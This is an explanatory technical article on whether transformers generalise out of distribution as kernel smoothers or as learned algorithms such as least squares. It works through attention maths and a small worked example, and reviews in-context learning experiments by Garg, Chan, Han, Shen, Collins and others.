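# Whether transformers behave as kernel smoothers or as learned algorithms out of distribution

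## Attention, in-context learning and what counts as a novel input

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and predicts what comes next. Today's large language models are transformers. Researchers have two descriptions of how a transformer handles an input unlike those in its training data. In the first, the transformer is a kernel smoother, which compares the new input with examples whose answers it already has and averages those answers, giving more weight to examples that are more similar to the input. In the second, the transformer contains a learned algorithm, such as one for fitting a line to points, and runs it on any input it receives.

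Suppose we give a kernel smoother and a line-fitter three examples of the rule y = 2x, at x = −1, 0 and 1, so the answers are −2, 0 and 2. At x = 3, the line-fitter predicts 6. The smoother cannot predict more than 2, however it measures similarity, because its weights are never negative and add up to one, which keeps its prediction within the range of the answers it averages. Testing at x = 0 would not distinguish the two methods if the smoother treats left and right alike, because both would predict 0.

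The line-fitter's 6 comes from a standard formula. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, designs a small transformer for this kind of problem around the least squares prediction at a query point u:

$$\hat{y}(u) = \bar{y} + \frac{C}{V}\,(u - \bar{x})$$

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means of the inputs and answers, V is the variance of the inputs and C is the covariance of inputs and answers. In the small case both means are 0, V is 2/3 and C is 4/3, so the slope is 2 and the formula gives 6 at u = 3. The formula works equally well at u = 300, but it requires division, and it is not obvious which part of a transformer could do this.

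### What a transformer computes

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, with vectors of 512 numbers and stacks of six layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, and that does no processing itself. At the end, the network converts the vector at a position into a score for each possible next token.

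Attention is the only step at which positions exchange information. Strip it out and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the best a language model can do is guess the next token from the present one, "Obama" after "Barack". To exchange information, an attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and obtains a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The head's output at one position is then

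$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product q · k is large when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one; the whole operation goes by the name of softmax. In most language models a mask also limits each position to itself and the positions before it. Several heads run side by side (eight in the original design), each with its own matrices.

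The output of a head is thus a weighted average, which is the basis for describing transformers as smoothers. Dive into Deep Learning's *Queries, Keys, and Values* shows that Nadaraya–Watson regression, a classical smoother from 1964, is attention with a fixed measure of similarity. But a network made of averaging steps need not compute an average overall. The ceiling of 2 in the small case holds for an average of the answers themselves, whereas a head averages value vectors, which learned matrices have already transformed and later layers will transform again. Feed-forward layers between the attention steps are small nonlinear networks that process each position separately. They hold roughly two-thirds of the parameters in a standard block, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *The Transformer Block*.

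The remaining component is normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before or after a layer processes it. Under one common version, the vectors (1, 2, 3, 6) and (3, 6, 9, 18) produce the same output. This discards information about magnitude, so normalisation is a plausible cause when a network performs poorly on numbers larger than those in its training data. It also supplies the missing division. In Hagiwara's two-layer design, which omits the softmax, the first layer subtracts the means, the second computes C and V, and normalisation divides one by the other.

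A theoretical construction shows only that suitable weights exist. Hagiwara says it is still unclear whether training produces the solvers that earlier work constructed, and gives one experimental example in which it did. That training used a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and had the least squares answer itself as the target, which is much more help than a language model gets.

### Learning from the prompt

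In-context learning means improving at a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a language model continues with "dog". Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) use this example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* and note that a model trained on much of the internet may be learning the task from the prompt or retrieving one it learned in training. Nobody has a full inventory of what such a model has learned, so they studied the question in models whose training data they controlled.

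In their setting each prompt is a list of pairs followed by one unanswered input:

$$x_1, f(x_1), \; x_2, f(x_2), \; \ldots, \; x_k, f(x_k), \; x_{\text{query}}$$

The last item is the query input, which is unrelated to the query vector in attention. The model must predict f at that point. In the main experiments f is linear, f(x) = w · x, and the inputs and the weight vector w are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution in 20 dimensions. Each prompt gets a new w, so the network's weights cannot store the answer in advance, and only the pairs in the prompt provide information about which function it is. In the regression experiments a "task" is one such function.

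Garg and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters from random initial weights, using no text. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 fresh prompts each, about 32 million functions in total. The loss was the squared error after every prefix of the prompt, so one network learned to answer after one example, two, and so on. To speed up training, they began with inputs confined to five dimensions and prompts of 11 pairs, then increased both in stages.

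Another advantage of this setting is that statisticians already know good ways to solve the problem, which can serve as baselines. Ordinary least squares, the linear fit that minimises squared error, is the best possible method here and becomes exact once the prompt holds 20 examples. Nearest-neighbour averaging, a crude smoother, returns the mean answer of the few examples closest to the query input. A third baseline estimates w by averaging the products of inputs and answers. On prompts like those in training, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The two simpler baselines did far worse.

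Garg and colleagues took these errors as a sign that the network had learned a working method of regression, though on this evidence they claimed so only for prompts drawn the same way as the training prompts. Many procedures could give near-perfect answers on one distribution of prompts and disagree on others. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) state their conclusion in their title, *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*.

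### The prompt level and the training level

Either description, kernel smoother or learned algorithm, can apply at two levels. At the prompt level, the data are the examples in the prompt, and the question is how the answer depends on them while the weights stay fixed. At the training level, the data are the training set, and the question is how the weights, and therefore the answers, depend on it.

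The small case can show why the prompt and training levels need separate treatment. Suppose the network was trained only on lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1, and suppose it answers by averaging over lines from training, giving more weight to those that best fit the prompt. Its estimated slope would be near 1, and its answer at x = 3 would be at most 3. That is above 2, so the network is not smoothing the answers in the prompt, but it is also well short of 6. The reverse combination is just as possible. A network might correctly apply nearest-neighbour averaging to any prompt, however different from its training data. It would then be a smoother at the prompt level and a learned algorithm at the training level.

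Experiments support this. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested small transformers on stimuli with two features. The model sees the combinations AX and AW with one label and BW with another, then has to label BX. A model that uses only the first feature gives BX the same label as BW. A model that compares whole examples finds a tie, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW. When the transformers had learned the combinations during training, they followed the first-feature rule every time. When the same kind of information was in the prompt, they split between the two labels, as expected if they were comparing examples.

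That would be a tidy division of labour if it held for all transformers, and it does not. A language model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based in context, while one with a billion behaved almost purely by comparison. When Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences that demanded the rule, it too became rule-based in context. The training data, then, help to decide which description fits at the prompt level. (A "rule" in this test is only a boundary that ignores one feature, which is much less than an algorithm such as least squares.)

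With larger models, the contrast between levels can be the opposite. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. In one test, each sentence named a fictional celebrity and then described them, and the model had to match a description to one of four names. It was nearly always right with the sentences in the prompt, but almost never right after plain fine-tuning, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, so its score reflects a bias toward familiar endings as well as a failure to reverse the facts. Fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected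 body of knowledge.

In-context learning does not always outperform fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used both methods to teach artificial grammars to 18 open models, then tested whether the models rated grammatical strings as more probable than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better on the grammar being taught. On other grammars the two methods did equally well, and both generalised only to grammars close to the original. As the models became more proficient, the probabilities they assigned to strings under the two methods also diverged, so equal scores need not mean that the methods generalise in the same way.

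The two levels can compete inside one network. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024, with a different Chan as first author) models a transformer as a gate that selects between a predictor using the prompt and a predictor using the weights. It derives conditions under which in-context learning appears during training and later fades. The result of a test of prompt-level behaviour may therefore apply to only one stage of training.

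### Kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" means that a test input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but the phrase is not very useful unless we specify what changed. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), a mathematical study of a one-layer network, distinguishes a change in the functions (task shift), a change in the inputs (covariate shift) and a mismatch between the query input and the other inputs in the same prompt (query shift). A finer division is more useful for comparing smoothers with algorithms.

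| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Inputs lie farther out | A query at x = 3 after examples between −1 and 1 |
| Input subspace | Inputs vary along fewer or different directions | Garg and colleagues confine inputs to 10 of 20 dimensions |
| Task | Functions come from a different distribution | A slope of 2 after training on slopes from −1 to 1 |
| Label scale | Answers grow or shrink while inputs stay put | Garg and colleagues multiply w by factors from 1/3 to 3 |
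| Sequence length | The prompt is longer or shorter | 100 examples after training on at most 40 |
| Situation | An agent's surroundings or powers differ | A coding agent trained on practice projects gets access to a live system |

In the first row, the query x = 3 is novel relative to the prompt because it is far from the examples there, but inputs like it appeared many times in training if the network was trained on inputs between −5 and 5. A correct answer of 6 would therefore be evidence against smoothing over the prompt, but little evidence about how the network behaves beyond its training range.

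"Subspace" causes similar confusion. The row above concerns the subspace of the inputs, whereas *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) trains on weight vectors w from one subspace and tests on vectors at an angle to it, which is a task shift. "Covariate shift" is a broader term, which *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) uses for changes to the inputs' mean, their spread in different directions, or their subspace.

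Scaling the targets in a prompt cannot show whether a transformer is behaving as a kernel smoother or as a learned least squares algorithm. Tripling every target triples the least squares prediction, and also the prediction of a smoother whose weights depend only on the inputs. A network that breaks down when the targets grow is therefore departing from both methods. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) runs a test of this kind by changing the targets in systems of 20 equations with 5 unknowns. Some growth in error is expected there, because when targets are ten times as large, even a perfectly proportional method has squared errors a hundred times as large.

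Prompt length matters both in training and at test time. For the one-layer network in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, the error beyond that of the best linear predictor shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N², where M is the number of examples in the test prompt and N is the number in each training prompt, so more examples at test time cannot fully make up for short training prompts. Length was already a concern in the original transformer, where Vaswani and colleagues marked word positions with sine waves partly because they hoped the network would handle longer sequences than it had trained on.

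Situation shift is the least exact of the six because an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, has no single vector w that an experimenter can rotate or scale. Its circumstances change in many respects at once, and features that always occurred together in training can occur separately.

### Why the difference matters for deployed models

Developers can test a model on only a small sample of the inputs it will receive after release. If its behavior on a new input is in effect an average of its behavior on similar training examples, developers need to find out which examples are nearby and fill gaps in coverage with more data of the missing kind. Far from all the examples, such a model's behavior should be confused more often than purposeful. If training has taught the model a procedure, the nearest examples are a less reliable guide, because the procedure may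 still work in full on kinds of input nobody tested. That would be good if the procedure were the one developers intended, but a different procedure that happened to give the same results in training would carry over just as well and make the model competent at the wrong task.

Neither kind of model is safer in general. Suppose the true relation in the small case levels off at x = 1, so that the right answer at x = 3 is 2. A smoother that puts most of its weight on the nearest example is then almost exactly right, while the line-fitter is wrong by 4, and its error grows as x increases. The three examples are the same whether the relation levels off or continues in a straight line, so they can't show which model will be more accurate at x = 3.

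The cleanest experiments concern the prompt level, where researchers can write down both predictors and compare their predictions number by number. The behavior people most want to know about in a deployed model, such as whether it stays honest in an unfamiliar setting, depends heavily on what training did to its weights. Applying a regression result to that behavior requires a further argument connecting the prompt level to the weights.

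## Kernel smoothing: what it is and how far attention performs it

Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson published their classical smoother separately, in the same year. Given examples with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator predicts the answer at a query input x as

$$\hat{f}(x) = \sum_i w_i(x)\, y_i, \qquad w_i(x) = \frac{K(x, x_i)}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

The kernel K scores how similar two inputs are. If K is never negative, the weights aren't either, and the division makes them add up to one. The smoother has no fitting step. It stores its examples and computes the prediction when the query arrives.

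The usual first choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$K(x, x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where h is the bandwidth. An example at distance h from the query scores about 61% as much as an example at the query itself, and one at distance 3h scores about 1%. Authors scale h differently, so a bandwidth of 1 is not the same curve in every paper.

Take the small case again, with answers −2, 0 and 2 at x = −1, 0 and 1, a query at x = 3 and a bandwidth of 1. The squared distances are 16, 9 and 4, so the scores are e⁻⁸ = 0.0003, e⁻⁴·⁵ = 0.0111 and e⁻² = 0.1353. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.002, 0.076 and 0.922, and the prediction is

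$$-2 \times 0.002 + 0 \times 0.076 + 2 \times 0.922 \approx 1.84$$

The rule y = 2x gives 6, and no choice of bandwidth brings the smoother's prediction that high. With h = 3 the prediction drops to 0.43, and with h = 0.5 it rounds to 2.00. As h shrinks, all the weight moves to the last example and the prediction approaches its ceiling of 2.

### From softmax attention to the Gaussian kernel

Attention scores similarity with a dot product instead of a distance. Expanding the square, ‖q − kᵢ‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖kᵢ‖² − 2 q·kᵢ, connects the two:

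$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\tau}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert q \rVert^2}{2\tau}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert k_i \rVert^2}{2\tau}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q - k_i \rVert^2}{2\tau}\right)$$

Here τ is the temperature, which divides the scores before the exponential; in standard attention it is √d. The factor containing only q is the same for every example, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. If all the keys have the same length, the factor containing only kᵢ cancels too. The remaining factor is then a Gaussian kernel with h² = τ, so the head computes a Nadaraya–Watson average of its value vectors.

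The temperature τ therefore sets the bandwidth h, and lowering τ narrows the average. In the original transformer, each head uses vectors of 64 numbers, so τ = 8 and h is about 2.8. This bandwidth is measured in the units of the query and key vectors, whose scale the network learns. Doubling every query and key has the same effect as halving h, so training can produce any bandwidth without changing the temperature.

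*Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning* (Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) credits *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) with first pointing out the connection between attention and kernel smoothing. In the 2019 version, the queries and keys share one learned matrix, which makes the similarity symmetric. Experiments suggest that sharing the matrix does little harm to a transformer's performance.

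When key lengths differ, the factor exp(‖kᵢ‖²/2τ) remains in the attention weights and favours long keys whatever the query is. Suppose the keys are the single numbers 1 and 3, the query is 1 and τ = 1. A Gaussian kernel gives 7.4 times more weight to the key at 1, which matches the query exactly, while the dot product gives 7.4 times more weight to the key at 3. The head still computes an average with positive weights, so its output stays in the range of its values, but closer keys no longer always get more weight.

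A deeper network can compute the Gaussian smoother without the condition on key lengths. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) constructs a five-layer transformer that does this exactly. Its early layers compute the squared distance from the query to each example and write the result into the vectors. The last layer applies the softmax to those distances and averages the answers. One set of weights works for every bounded function and every set of points in a bounded region, as long as the prompt length and the bandwidth stay fixed. Each layer needs as many heads as the number of examples times the number of input dimensions, so 32 examples in three dimensions need 96 heads per layer. The construction does not guarantee that training will find such a solution.

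### At the edge of the examples and beyond

In the middle of the data, errors on one side of the query offset errors on the other, which is why the small smoother is exact at x = 0. At x = 1 there are no examples on the right to offset those on the left, so the smoother predicts 0.99 instead of 2, even though the correct answer is among the examples.

Adding examples does not remove this edge bias. Even if they densely filled the interval from −1 to 1, a smoother with a small bandwidth h would still underestimate at x = 1 by about 1.6h, because the examples it averages lie 0.8h to the left on average and the slope is 2. Narrowing the bandwidth reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because it averages fewer examples. Statisticians often correct the bias by fitting a line to the examples near the query instead of averaging them, and local linear attention does the same in transformers.

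Farther out, the prediction levels off at the nearest example's answer because that example gets almost all the weight. With a Gaussian kernel, the weight on the example at 0 relative to the one at 1 is exp(−(2x − 1)/2h²). For h = 1, this ratio is 0.08 at x = 3 and less than 0.0001 at x = 10.

This collapse happens because the Gaussian falls steeply, and smoothers with other kernels can behave differently. The Hilbert estimate, which Abedsoltan and colleagues use in their theory, has the kernel 1/‖x − x′‖ᵈ, where d is the number of input dimensions, and no bandwidth to choose. When a query is far from all the examples, they are almost equally distant from it, so they get almost equal weights and the prediction approaches the mean answer.

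| Query x | Least squares | Gaussian kernel, h = 1 | Softmax of x·xᵢ, τ = 1 | Hilbert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.84 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.13 |

The softmax column uses the raw inputs as queries and keys, and it differs from the Gaussian column only because the key at 0 is shorter than the other two. The Hilbert estimate reproduces the answer at x = 1 because its score there is infinite, but at x = 3 it is further from the truth than the Gaussian estimate. We therefore can't determine a model's predictions far from its examples just from knowing that it is a smoother, only that they stay between −2 and 2 here.

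### What the rest of the network changes

Whether those limits carry over to a whole transformer depends on which other components are at work.

Like a kernel smoother, an attention head outputs a weighted average, whatever similarity scores it learns. Those scores need not be symmetric, as a textbook kernel is. The query and key matrices are separate, so training determines which features count, and the score from one position to another can be high while the reverse score is low. A head can also score by position in the sequence and ignore content.

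Learned values can remove the limits. If the value matrix triples the answers, the Gaussian smoother in the small case returns 5.5 at x = 3, which looks like successful extrapolation. But at x = 0.5 the same head returns 1.6, where the right answer is 1. A head can therefore produce outputs outside the range of the examples much more easily than it can follow the rule there.

Adding several heads can also push the prediction outside the range of the answers, because each head has its own output matrix, which can flip the sign of its contribution. For example, twice the smoother with h = 1 minus the smoother with h = 3 gives 2 × 1.84 − 0.43 = 3.25 at x = 3. The combined weights on the three answers are −0.22, −0.18 and 1.40. They add up to one, but two are negative, and a predictor with negative weights is not a kernel smoother.

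Stacking layers of averaging does not by itself move predictions outside the range of the original answers, since an average of averages stays within that range. But transformer layers add their outputs to the residual stream, and flipping an output's sign turns that addition into subtraction. One layer can then smooth the answers and subtract the result from the originals, and a later layer can smooth the errors that remain. Repeating such corrections is one way to arrive at gradient descent, the rival account of what the layers compute. Depth can also make predictions nonlinear in the answers. Once an early head has mixed answers into the vectors, later queries and keys depend on the answers as well as the inputs, so doubling all the answers does not necessarily double the prediction.

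Feed-forward layers face no constraint of this sort. They can turn 1.84 into 6, or into anything else.

### How much of attention has to be learned

If attention mostly performs a generic comparison, its learned matrices should matter little. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this by fixing all key, query and value matrices to the identity, so that each vector is used unchanged in all three roles. They compared this simplified model with a normal GPT-2-type transformer on five synthetic tasks: linear regression with one noise level, linear regression with two, sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees. The simplified model did about as well on all of them. On the neural-network task, it also performed well at prompt lengths absent from its training, where the normal model did poorly.

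This is good evidence that attention does not need a finely tuned measure of similarity for such tasks. It is weak evidence for smoothing, because the simplified model is not a smoother. It replaces the softmax with division by the sum of absolute values, which preserves signs, so an example whose dot product with the query is negative gets a negative weight. The model also still has learned values in effect, because a learned projection follows each attention step, and projecting an average gives the same result as averaging projected vectors. From the second layer on, the vectors it compares also depend on training.

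On linear regression with 20 input dimensions and at most 40 examples, both models came close to well-tuned ridge regression. In similar experiments by Garg and colleagues, averaging the nearest neighbours did far worse than the transformer. Forty points in 20 dimensions are too sparse for any to be close to the query, so a network that does well must use more than closeness between the raw inputs.

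Abedsoltan and colleagues argue for smoothing by showing that a single attention-like layer can compute the Hilbert estimate, with no training on similar tasks. This estimate is consistent, meaning that as the number of examples grows, its prediction converges to the best possible one at almost every input from the distribution that supplied the examples, but not necessarily elsewhere. In the small case, a million more examples between −1 and 1 would leave the Hilbert prediction at x = 3 below 2.

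They also separated the benefit of more training tasks from the benefit of more examples per prompt. A plain feed-forward network that received the whole prompt as one long vector improved with more training tasks, but more examples per prompt didn't help and sometimes made it worse. When the same kind of network received only the output of a fixed averaging step, it improved with more examples but not with more training tasks. Given both inputs, it improved in both ways. Averaging over the prompt can therefore explain why more examples help, but anything a model has learned about which tasks are common must affect its predictions through another mechanism.

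### Reading a smoother off the attention weights

Shen and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 functions whose inputs were points on an ordinary sphere. Each function was a random mixture of ten smooth waves over the sphere. To look for the kernel inside the trained networks, they measured how well the last layer's attention weights correlated, within each prompt, with a Gaussian kernel of the distance to the query. They averaged these correlations over 5,000 test prompts at each prompt length.

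| Examples in the prompt | Average correlation | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The highest correlation is the least informative because it is based on only four pairs of numbers, which can easily line up by chance. The average p-value falls below the customary 0.05 only at 32 examples, and a correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variance. Most prompts showed a positive relation, but 412 of the 5,000 prompts with four examples and 229 of those with 16 examples did not. The histograms of the correlations omit these cases.

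Even a much higher correlation would be far from enough to call the model a smoother, as the small case shows. The least squares prediction is also a weighted sum of the answers, and at x = 3 its weights on the three examples are −1.17, 0.33 and 1.83. These weights add up to one, are larger for closer examples, and have a correlation of 0.90 with the Gaussian kernel. Yet least squares predicts 6 and the Gaussian smoother predicts 1.84. The predictions differ only because of the size and sign of the weights, which a correlation ignores.

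The same problem arises on the sphere. All points have the same length, so a larger dot product always means a smaller distance. When points are drawn as Shen and colleagues drew them, the plain dot product correlates with their Gaussian kernel at about 0.9. A method that weighted answers by dot products, including negative ones, would pass the test by a wider margin than the trained network did.

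Shen and colleagues used a softmax in the last layer, which guarantees that the layer's output is a weighted average of its values, so their experiment could test only whether the weights fall with distance. To conclude that the network smooths the prompt's answers, we would also need to know that those values are the answers themselves, rather than something earlier layers computed from them, and that nothing later alters the average.

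A more direct test, which doesn't use the attention weights, changes one answer in the prompt slightly, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, and measures how far the prediction moves. For a smoother whose weights depend only on the inputs, the movement divided by the change is exactly that example's weight. These weights can't be negative and must add up to one across all the examples. With least squares, the prediction at x = 3 would instead move in the opposite direction to a change in the answer at x = −1.

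Shen and colleagues also fed five sentences to the language model GPT-2 and plotted the attention scores from one head in its last layer, sorted from highest to lowest. They find that the curves look somewhat like a kernel. Sorting makes any list of numbers slope downward, so the plots add little evidence.

### Language models voting with their examples

In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test by trying to reproduce the answers of a real language model. The model, GPT-J, has six billion parameters and 28 layers of 16 heads. It classified texts in six tasks after seeing labelled examples in the prompt. Two tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive (SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes), one was to judge how two sentences relate logically (MNLI), and three were to judge whether a tweet was hateful, ironic or offensive.

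For each head, Han and colleagues weighted each example by the highest attention it received from the final position, then predicted the label with the largest total weight. On SST-2, the predictions from one head in layer 17 matched GPT-J's own answers 89.2% of the time. On the other tasks, agreement for the best head on each task ranged from 63% on MNLI to 84% on Rotten Tomatoes. With a single head for all six tasks, agreement ranged from 62% to 82%.

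Other measurements are consistent with this account. Among the examples, attention concentrated on the label tokens, and linear fits could recover the labels from the value vectors at those tokens. Heads whose votes better matched the model's output also tended to attend more to examples for which GPT-J, reading each text alone, made next-word predictions similar to those for the test input, though this correlation was modest.

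The agreement figures need a baseline. Five of the six tasks have two possible answers, so chance agreement on those is around one half. Picking the best of 448 heads after seeing the results raises the score further. On the tweet tasks, GPT-J was right only 52% to 54% of the time, so the heads there were matching answers that were close to guesses. Any weighted vote also tends to return whichever label is more frequent in the prompt. If the model has the same tendency, a head can match it without measuring similarity. The natural control would be a vote that weights every example equally.

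Han and colleagues name two findings their account does not explain. Language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas a kernel average is the same in any order. The models also stay fairly accurate when the labels in the prompt are random, although a kernel average of random labels should be random too. Han and colleagues suggest that models also draw on linguistic knowledge from training. That seems right, so the kernel average describes one contribution to the model's answer.

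Classification also hides a smoother's most important limitation. In a vote over labels, a label missing from the prompt gets no votes, which is the counterpart of the ceiling of 2. Both labels are normally present in sentiment classification, so this limit usually has no effect. For the translation prompt in the opening section, however, a smoother over the answers can return only "house" or "cat". A language model that continues with "dog" has used the prompt to identify the kind of task but taken the answer from its weights.

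The theory behind the experiment is also an approximation. Han and colleagues model text as the output of a mixture of hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each step. They prove that ideal Bayesian inference over a prompt approaches a kernel regression as examples accumulate, up to an error that depends on how far the task differs from the pretraining text. The kernel in the proof is an inner product, which can be negative, unlike the exponential kernel in attention. The 2023 abstract hypothesized that language models can simulate kernel regression. The abstract of the published version, *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2025), more cautiously offers kernel regression as a perspective on in-context learning.

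### A smoother as the last layer

One can build a kernel smoother into a network, rather than infer one from a trained network, and measure how much accuracy is lost. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, did this with TabICL, a transformer that takes in the labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of further rows without training on that table. Their version, KernelICL, replaces the small feed-forward network at the end of TabICL with an explicit kernel, so that every prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the table.

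After fine-tuning on synthetic tables, the model's mean accuracy on 55 real two-class datasets was 82.87% with a Gaussian kernel, 82.88% with the exponential dot product of standard attention and 82.79% with a plain average over nearest neighbours. The same architecture with a feed-forward ending, fine-tuned in the same way, reached 82.91%, so requiring the model to end in an average lowered mean accuracy by at most 0.12 percentage points.

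Using a symmetric representation for labelled rows and query rows improved accuracy slightly. The two normally play different roles in the transformer, so the same row gets a different vector in each role. Miftachov and colleagues passed the labelled rows through a second time as queries, which puts both kinds in one space where the distances between them are meaningful. With the Gaussian kernel, this step raised accuracy from 82.44% to 82.87%, so separate learned representations for queries and keys gave no advantage here.

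For a typical prediction, the Gaussian version averaged over the equivalent of 29% of a table's labelled rows, based on how evenly the weights were spread. In a large table, that is thousands of rows. Users can narrow the kernel to a handful of rows that a person could inspect, but accuracy fell to 81.28% with five neighbours per prediction.

Most of the predictive skill comes from the learned representation. With a similar number of neighbours, the nearest-neighbour version was about five percentage points more accurate than ordinary nearest neighbours on the raw columns. On a diabetes dataset with 154 test patients, using five neighbours gave 75.3% accuracy in the learned space and 68.8% in the raw space. Neighbours chosen in the learned space were closer to the patient in blood glucose and body mass, the main risk factors, than those chosen in the raw space, but less close in skin thickness.

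KernelICL's last step is a kernel smoother by construction, so it is a useful test of how much that description tells us about a model. Before the kernel compares anything, the transformer computes its representation from the whole table, including the labels, and those earlier layers could run a learned algorithm. In the small case, suppose they fit a line, then place the query at its fitted value and each example at its answer. A Gaussian smoother over those positions, with bandwidth 1, returns 0.97 at x = 0.5, close to the line's answer of 1, whereas a smoother over the raw inputs returned 0.53. At x = 3 it returns 2, because the average cannot leave the range of the answers. Inside that range, a final smoothing step hardly restricts what the whole model computes, and with two classes the correct answer is always inside it. Miftachov and colleagues, in a version titled *Inspectable Tabular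 Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, describe the benefit as "prediction-layer inspectability", a claim about the last step only, which the construction supports.

### When the functions become steeper

Most of these experiments test models on data much like their training data. KernelICL is a partial exception because it was fine-tuned on synthetic tables of at most 1,024 rows and tested on real datasets of up to 109,099 rows, though the labelled rows and query rows still come from the same table. GPT-J's training text is too broad for anyone to say how novel the prompts were.

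*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) has the clearest example of a deliberate distribution shift. It studies a single softmax head whose values are the answers in the prompt, so the model is a kernel smoother by design and training can change only how it measures similarity. The weight on example i is proportional to exp(xᵢᵀMx), where xᵢ is the example's input, x is the query and M is a learned matrix. A larger M concentrates the weight on a smaller neighbourhood of the query, which the paper calls the attention window.

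The best window depends on how fast the training functions vary. They measure this by the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope a function reaches anywhere. Averaging over a wide window blurs a steep function, and averaging over a narrow one leaves in the noise on the answers. For inputs on a sphere, Collins and colleagues prove that the best M is a fixed matrix times a number that grows with

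$$\Lambda = \frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where n is the number of examples and σ² the variance of the noise. With five input dimensions and functions made of two linear pieces joined at a kink, this number grows at least as fast as Λ to the power 1/7 and at most as fast as Λ to the power 2/7. In training runs M did grow larger for steeper functions and longer prompts, and it grew more slowly when there was more noise.

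If the answers depend on only a few directions in the input space, then under further assumptions about the inputs, the best M ignores all the other directions. Two inputs that differ only in those other directions then count as identical, which is a simple case of learned similarity.

An attention head cannot adjust its window without the softmax. Each example's weight would then be xᵢᵀMx, so multiplying M by ten would multiply every weight by ten and keep their proportions the same. Collins and colleagues prove that on the kinked functions, the error of a head without the softmax stays above a fixed multiple of L² however long the prompt is.

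They then changed the functions between training and testing. One head trained on linear functions, another on kinked ones and a third on cosine waves, all with L = 1. Each did about equally well on all three families, including the two it had not trained on. Next they trained heads on cosine waves that were ten times or one tenth as steep, and tested them on cosine waves with L = 1. Error rose sharply in both cases. A head trained on linear functions with L = 1 did well on the same test.

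A smoother with a fixed bandwidth should behave this way because it has learned only how wide a neighbourhood to average over. A change in steepness makes the task harder even within a familiar family of functions, while a new family with the same steepness is no harder. Least squares on linear functions would show the opposite pattern, since it would still fit lines with triple the slope but would fit waves poorly. This difference can be used to identify smoothing under task shift, though Collins and colleagues established the smoothing pattern only for one layer that could do nothing but smooth.

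Their test used a sphere, which has no edge, so it does not cover the situation in the small case. With enough examples spread over the sphere, every query has neighbours on all sides. Shen and colleagues also used a sphere, so neither study tested edge bias or distant queries, where a smoother and a line-fitter disagree most.

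## Learning algorithms run inside a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, with its weights fixed. Gradient descent fits a model by changing its parameters in steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. A network can run gradient descent within a forward pass because the vectors inside it change from layer to layer, and they can carry the parameters or the errors of a second, much smaller model that exists only for the current prompt.

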